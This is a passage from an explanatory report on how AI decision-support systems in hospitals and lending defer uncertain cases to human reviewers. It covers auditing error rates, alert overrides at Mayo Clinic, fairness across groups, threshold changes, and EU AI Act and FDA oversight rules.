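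Some designs make people choose from the system's list. If 90% of lists contain the right diagnosis, a reviewer who can't look beyond the list will be wrong in the other 10% of cases. A reviewer who would have got half of those right alone now makes five extra errors in every 100 cases, even if the lists prevent more than five elsewhere. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to cap how often such errors happen. Using people's recorded answers from two studies, they found a trade-off between preventing them and raising average accuracy. An "other" option lets reviewers avoid these errors, though they may be slow to use it.

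A list also leaves out things a doctor needs to know. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of these lists for human decisions is unclear because the guarantee has no simple connection to the person's goals. For example, a list of indigestion and heart attack doesn't show whether the chance of a heart attack is 2% or 40%, and the right action may depend on that. A calibrated probability beside each diagnosis would supply this information.

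Medical studies of conformal sets have mostly examined the sets rather than the people using them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for cervical cell images with the sets of labels given by several experts. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class, but they often added classes that the experts thought unlikely, which a reviewer would have to spend time ruling out.

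The guarantee can also be weaker in a particular hospital than it sounds, because it is an average over all the samples of past cases that a hospital might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on too few past cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number. With a 90% target and only 19 past cases, about one hospital in 12 would have lists that contain the right answer less than 80% of the time. With 999 past cases, almost none would.

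### A stronger model or the right specialist

A system can pass an uncertain case to a second model before deferring to a person. This safely reduces deferrals only if the second model has information or abilities that the first lacks.

Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, and the service lets the system answer a middle-band case whenever a second model agrees with the first. Each model is wrong on 20 of the 200 cases. The number of deferrals and the number of wrong answers both depend on how many of those errors the two models share.

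| | Errors unrelated | Half of the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases on which the models agree | 164 | 180 |
| Wrong answers among them | 2 (1.2%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 36 | 20 |
| Daily reviews, with the low band | 136 | 120 |
| Daily errors | 15.8 | 23 |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model is as good as a new laboratory value. If they share half of their errors, the risk on the cases where they agree is above the 5% threshold, so answering those cases would lower the standard of evidence. With shared errors, the operator would see more agreement and fewer reviews, and might conclude that the second model was working better. Models trained on similar data may well share errors, and an operator can only find out by comparing them on cases with known answers.

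Yang and Wu's results show how much the choice of second model could matter. Qwen chose to defer at once in 33 of the 200 states. Gemini and GPT both chose to decide in 21 of those 33, so passing Qwen's deferrals to either model would have removed most of them. Those deferrals may still have been needed, because a model that chooses to decide can be wrong. Yang and Wu stress that the differences don't show which model is safer.

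The second model doesn't have to be larger, and sometimes it isn't needed. Strong and colleagues tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on answers from one with 70 billion, after filtering out most of the wrong answers. With the internal score, the small model did as well as the large one on average across all deferral rates, and it produced each answer in about 8% of the time. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers and keep patients' records private.

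Routing each deferred case to the right specialist can prevent errors without adding reviews. If general reviewers are wrong on 5% of the 100 daily low-band cases and the right specialists on 2%, routing prevents three errors a day. It can also reduce the number of reviews if general reviewers would have referred some cases on anyway. If they would have referred 30, the total would be 130 reviews. A router that always picks the right specialist needs only 100, but one that picks the wrong specialist for 40 cases needs 140. Methods that choose between several experts need records of how well each person does on each kind of case. Neither Yang and Wu's comparison nor Strong and colleagues' pilot tested routing with working clinicians, so the saving in practice remains to be measured.

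## How can an operator tell whether a system defers too much or too little?

Reviewers notice needless deferrals because they spend time on them, but a wrong answer that the system gives on its own may go unnoticed for months or permanently. When the service with 1,000 cases a day defers only its low band, reviewers open 100 cases a day, including 60 that the system would have answered correctly. Nobody reviews the other 900 cases, and the system gets 27 of them wrong.

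Managers hear far more about over-deferral than about under-deferral, so their natural response is to raise the threshold for deferral. The complaints stop, but the system makes more errors, and most of them go unnoticed, as before. Some errors are discovered when a patient returns sicker or a customer complains, and one notorious case can lead a service to defer too much for a while. But the number discovered depends on who complains as well as on how often the system is wrong.

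### Auditing the answered cases

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases the system answered. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%

If an audit of about 300 cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the system's error rate is about 1%, because a system with an error rate of 1% or more would rarely produce a sample with no errors. For an error-free audit of n cases, the limit is roughly 3 / n. The limit rises quickly once the audit finds errors.

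| Errors found in 300 cases | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 3% | 5.2% |

The 1,000-case service would find about nine. It could spread the audit over ten days, adding 30 reviews to the usual 100 a day.

An audit that finds no errors in 300 cases is weak evidence when the error is very rare. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,800 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. An audit of 300 of these would almost certainly have found none, and its upper limit on the error rate, 1%, would be higher than the rate of cancer among all the women screened. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, auditors would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

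Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose the 300 cases are yes-or-no questions from the high band, where the system is wrong on 1% and people on 5%. The auditors will disagree with the system on about 18 cases and be wrong in about 15 of those. A service that counted every disagreement as a system error would estimate the system's error rate at 6%, and might start deferring cases that reviewers get wrong more often than the system does. The service should therefore check disagreements against another reading or a later fact, such as a biopsy result. Auditors should also judge each case before they see the system's answer, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to approve its errors.

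The most useful cases for setting the threshold are those just on the confident side of it. A random sample of 300 answers would include only about 67 from the middle band. If the service instead audits 150 from each band, it should find one or two errors in the high band and about 15 in the middle band. It then has to weight the two error rates by band size to get the overall rate of 3%. At the middle band's error rate, leaving that band to the system is under-deferral if an error is worse than 20 reviews.

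An operator can check for over-deferral in the same way if the software records the answer it would have given on each deferred case. The high band still needs some auditing, because random checks are one of the few ways to find errors the system makes with full confidence.

### What the daily numbers can hide

Between audits, operators rely on measures that are quicker to collect.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
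| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral rate | Reviewers' workload | It can stay level while the system defers the wrong cases, and it can rise because patients are sicker |
| Share of deferrals in which review changed the decision | How often reviewers disagree with the system | It counts right answers that reviewers spoiled, and it falls if they approve cases without reading them |
| Response time | Delay and effort | A quick decision may be an easy one or a careless one, and a slow one may just have waited in a queue |
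| Override reasons | Why users say they rejected the advice | Users may pick whichever reason is quickest |
| Errors among answered cases | Possible under-deferral | The sample may be small, and the average may hide a bad band |
| Outcomes | Whether people came to harm | Harm may be rare, take years to appear and have other causes |

The share of changed decisions is the easiest of these to mistake for a measure of whether deferrals were useful, because it counts corrections and new errors alike. In the low band, reviewers change about 41 of 100 decisions, and 38 of those changes are corrections. If the service deferred the high band, reviewers would change about 41 of 700 decisions, but 35 of those changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An operator who saw only that 6% of decisions had changed might conclude that review was catching errors.

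The result also depends on how responses are counted. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* describes a way to measure responses to passive alerts, which nobody has to dismiss, by checking whether the problem that triggered each alert was still there later. Of 11,428 alerts, 56.1% had disappeared, including 80.9% of those about drug interactions. This suggests a much better response than the override rates of around 90% for interaction pop-ups, but an alert can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the warning, such as the end of a course of treatment. A hospital that switched from override rates to this measure could therefore appear to improve even if its staff responded to alerts as before.

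Workload needs several measures too. Xie and colleagues recommend that nurse managers separately track time, cognitive burden, alerts, alarms and work on data quality. With a single score, a manager might miss that nurses were getting fewer alerts but spending longer verifying data.

### Finding malfunctioning alerts

Dashboards can show that a number has changed, but they rarely show why. At Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues developed a routine for finding the cause, which they describe in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025). They screened all interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023, except those about drug interactions and allergies, for the ones users overrode most. Of roughly 1,500 different alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

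One analysis of the overrides ranked the alerts by how often they fired and looked for any whose daily count had at least doubled or halved. Another first narrowed the data by hospital, department and type of user. Both found the same trends. Ranking alone was quicker and didn't require knowing how the wards worked, but narrowing the data first showed where the problem was and whom it affected.

The team then showed the results to an existing panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff, and asked why each alert was needed and why people overrode it. One alert, which notified doctors that nobody had verified the medicines a patient was taking before admission, produced 13% of the overrides. Users overrode it 99% of the time. The panel explained that pharmacists and physicians share this task, and that the alert fired when a physician opened the list before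 the pharmacist had finished. An alert about suicidal thoughts, which users overrode 98% of the time, could fire because of an old diagnosis of depression, regardless of why the patient had come in.

Eight of the 11 alerts had fired at a steady rate, so a monitor that looked only for sudden changes would have missed them. The rate of the other three had risen sharply. One of these warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and it began firing more often in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The panel didn't recognise the alert, so the team interviewed the people who had built it and the people who received it. The team found no fault in the software's logic. The alert was meant for infection-control administrators, but it was now interrupting bedside nurses, who thought the task was outside their job. The team recommended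 sending it silently, and only to the administrators.

Al Wahsh and colleagues don't report how many overrides the redesign prevented or whether patients did better. Their method starts from alerts that fire often. A rare but vital alert that stopped working would produce no overrides and might never reach the panel, so the method detects excess warnings much more easily than missing ones. About half of the interruptions had a regulatory or compliance purpose, and a hospital can't always drop those just because staff ignore them.

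An operator could group deferrals by cause, such as a missing test or a particular scanner. If a few causes produce most of the deferrals, fixing those causes may help more than moving the deferral threshold.

### When the average hides a group

Suppose 900 of the service's daily cases come from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the system defers 10% of each. It answers the remaining 810 majority cases and 90 minority cases, and makes 27 errors. If 18 of the errors are in the majority and nine in the minority, the error rates are 2.2% and 10%. The system is probably overconfident about the minority and should defer more of their cases, even though equal deferral rates look fair.

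Deferring one group's cases more often than another's can also be a problem. If a system defers 70 of 900 majority cases and 30 of 100 minority cases, the overall rate is 10%, but people in the minority are nearly four times as likely to wait for a reviewer. The difference may be justified if their cases are harder for the system and reviewers decide them better. If the system defers them because it lacks data about the minority, better data might make those deferrals unnecessary.

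A random audit may include too few cases from a small group to estimate its error rate precisely. Of 300 answered cases, about 30 would come from the minority, and even if all 30 were right, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be nearly 10%. The service should therefore audit a separate sample from each group.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that having a model answer only when it is confident can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem under UK discrimination law. In one example, a lender's software withholds its uncertain predictions from loan officers. Applicants from groups with little credit data would go to unaided review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful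 discrimination even though the lender applies the same threshold to everyone.

They think it is legally safer to show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, though they say it is unclear whether flags improve decisions. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did better without unreliable predictions than with them, which is one reason to doubt that flags help, although the study didn't test flags.

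*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withholding predictions makes hospital decisions less fair. The study used emergency-department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge which would return within 30 days. A separate "auditor" model withheld predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain.

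The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but Brown and colleagues simulated their responses to the predictions. The simulated clinician always accepted a prediction about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. The clinician accepted predictions about other patients 20% of the time. In both groups, the clinician changed a decision only if the model's prediction was worse than the clinician's own assessment of the patient.

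The table gives the chance that a patient who had the bad outcome ranked above one who didn't. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which predictions to withhold.

| | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 77.2% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% to 78.4% |
| Triage, Boston | 80.4% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 80.6% to 81.1% |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 90.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.5% to 91.4% |
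| Discharge, Boston | 92.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 88.5% to 91.7% |

Discharge was the only case where withholding some predictions worked better than showing them all, and there clinicians were more accurate than the model. In Boston, clinicians would have done even better without the model.

Brown and colleagues measured fairness by comparing two groups' rates of correct warnings and false warnings, then averaging the two gaps. For example, if decisions catch 80% of ill patients in one group and 70% in the other, and wrongly flag 10% and 14% of the patients who aren't ill, the gaps are 10 and 4 points and the score is 7. They added up the scores for race, age and sex. With these realistic models, withholding predictions was often fairer than showing them all, and they didn't find the harm to particular groups that they had worried about.

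That is mildly reassuring, but the score compares errors in the final decisions, so it can't show whether one group lost the model's help more often. Adding three gaps together can hide a large one, and dividing patients into white and not white can hide poor results for a small group. The simulated clinician also accepted predictions more readily for elderly patients, which builds a difference by age into the results. It never treated a missing prediction as information, though real clinicians may. Brown and colleagues warn that an auditor model can itself go out of date and stop catching the main model's errors.

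### Changing the threshold

Suppose the manager of the 1,000-case service wants to raise the threshold from 5% to 15%, so that the system answers the middle band. The service should set the highest error rate it will accept before anyone sees test results, or people may be tempted to accept whatever rate the test produces. The limit should apply to the cases that would move from humans to the system, because the system is wrong on 10% of them, while the error rate on all answered cases would rise only from 1% to 3%.

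The service can then test the change silently: reviewers keep deciding the middle band while the system records what it would have answered. Five days would give 1,000 cases, with about 100 errors by the system and 50 by the reviewers. Testing on past cases is faster but can mislead, as it did when researchers used older images to set a mammography threshold in London. A silent test can't show how reviewers will behave once their queue is shorter and has a different mix of cases.

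Somebody then has to approve the change, and the service should record who approved it, on what evidence, and whether the reason was better information or a staff shortage. Somebody also has to remain responsible after the launch. Mayo Clinic asked the people who proposed an alert for a follow-up report within three months, but Al Wahsh and colleagues found it unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for refining alerts. They recommend giving each alert a continuing owner. Xie and colleagues add that a nurse's own digital skills can't make up for inadequate staffing or unclear accountability, which the organisation has to fix.

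Finally, the service should decide in advance what results would make it restore the old threshold. It might audit 30 of the newly answered cases a day for ten days, and reverse the change if it finds 40 or more errors among the 300. If the true error rate is 10%, as the silent test suggested, the service would reverse the change by chance about 4% of the time. If the rate is 15%, it would reverse the change about 80% of the time. A lower limit would catch more real problems but also reverse more good changes.

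### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act will require providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

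These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027 and to products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the Annex III uses and medical devices under Annex I. The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. That could help an operator compare errors across ethnic groups.

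The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the subject when it decides which decision-support software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some of this software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software is exempt. The guidance revised the 2022 version and took effect on 6 January 2026. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so it doesn't cover an AI system that reads mammograms.

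Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes another condition, that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that decided cases without a professional would hardly meet that condition. The FDA has also said it will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The guidance isn't legally binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out, but it describes how the agency interprets the law.

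Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's condition on independent review mentions reviewers' workload. Both depend on a person being able to question the software, yet Sargeant and colleagues note that reviewers may lack the time, training or information to do so. A European regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if a reviewer has ten seconds per case, or that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues, but neither phrase sets a maximum caseload. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.
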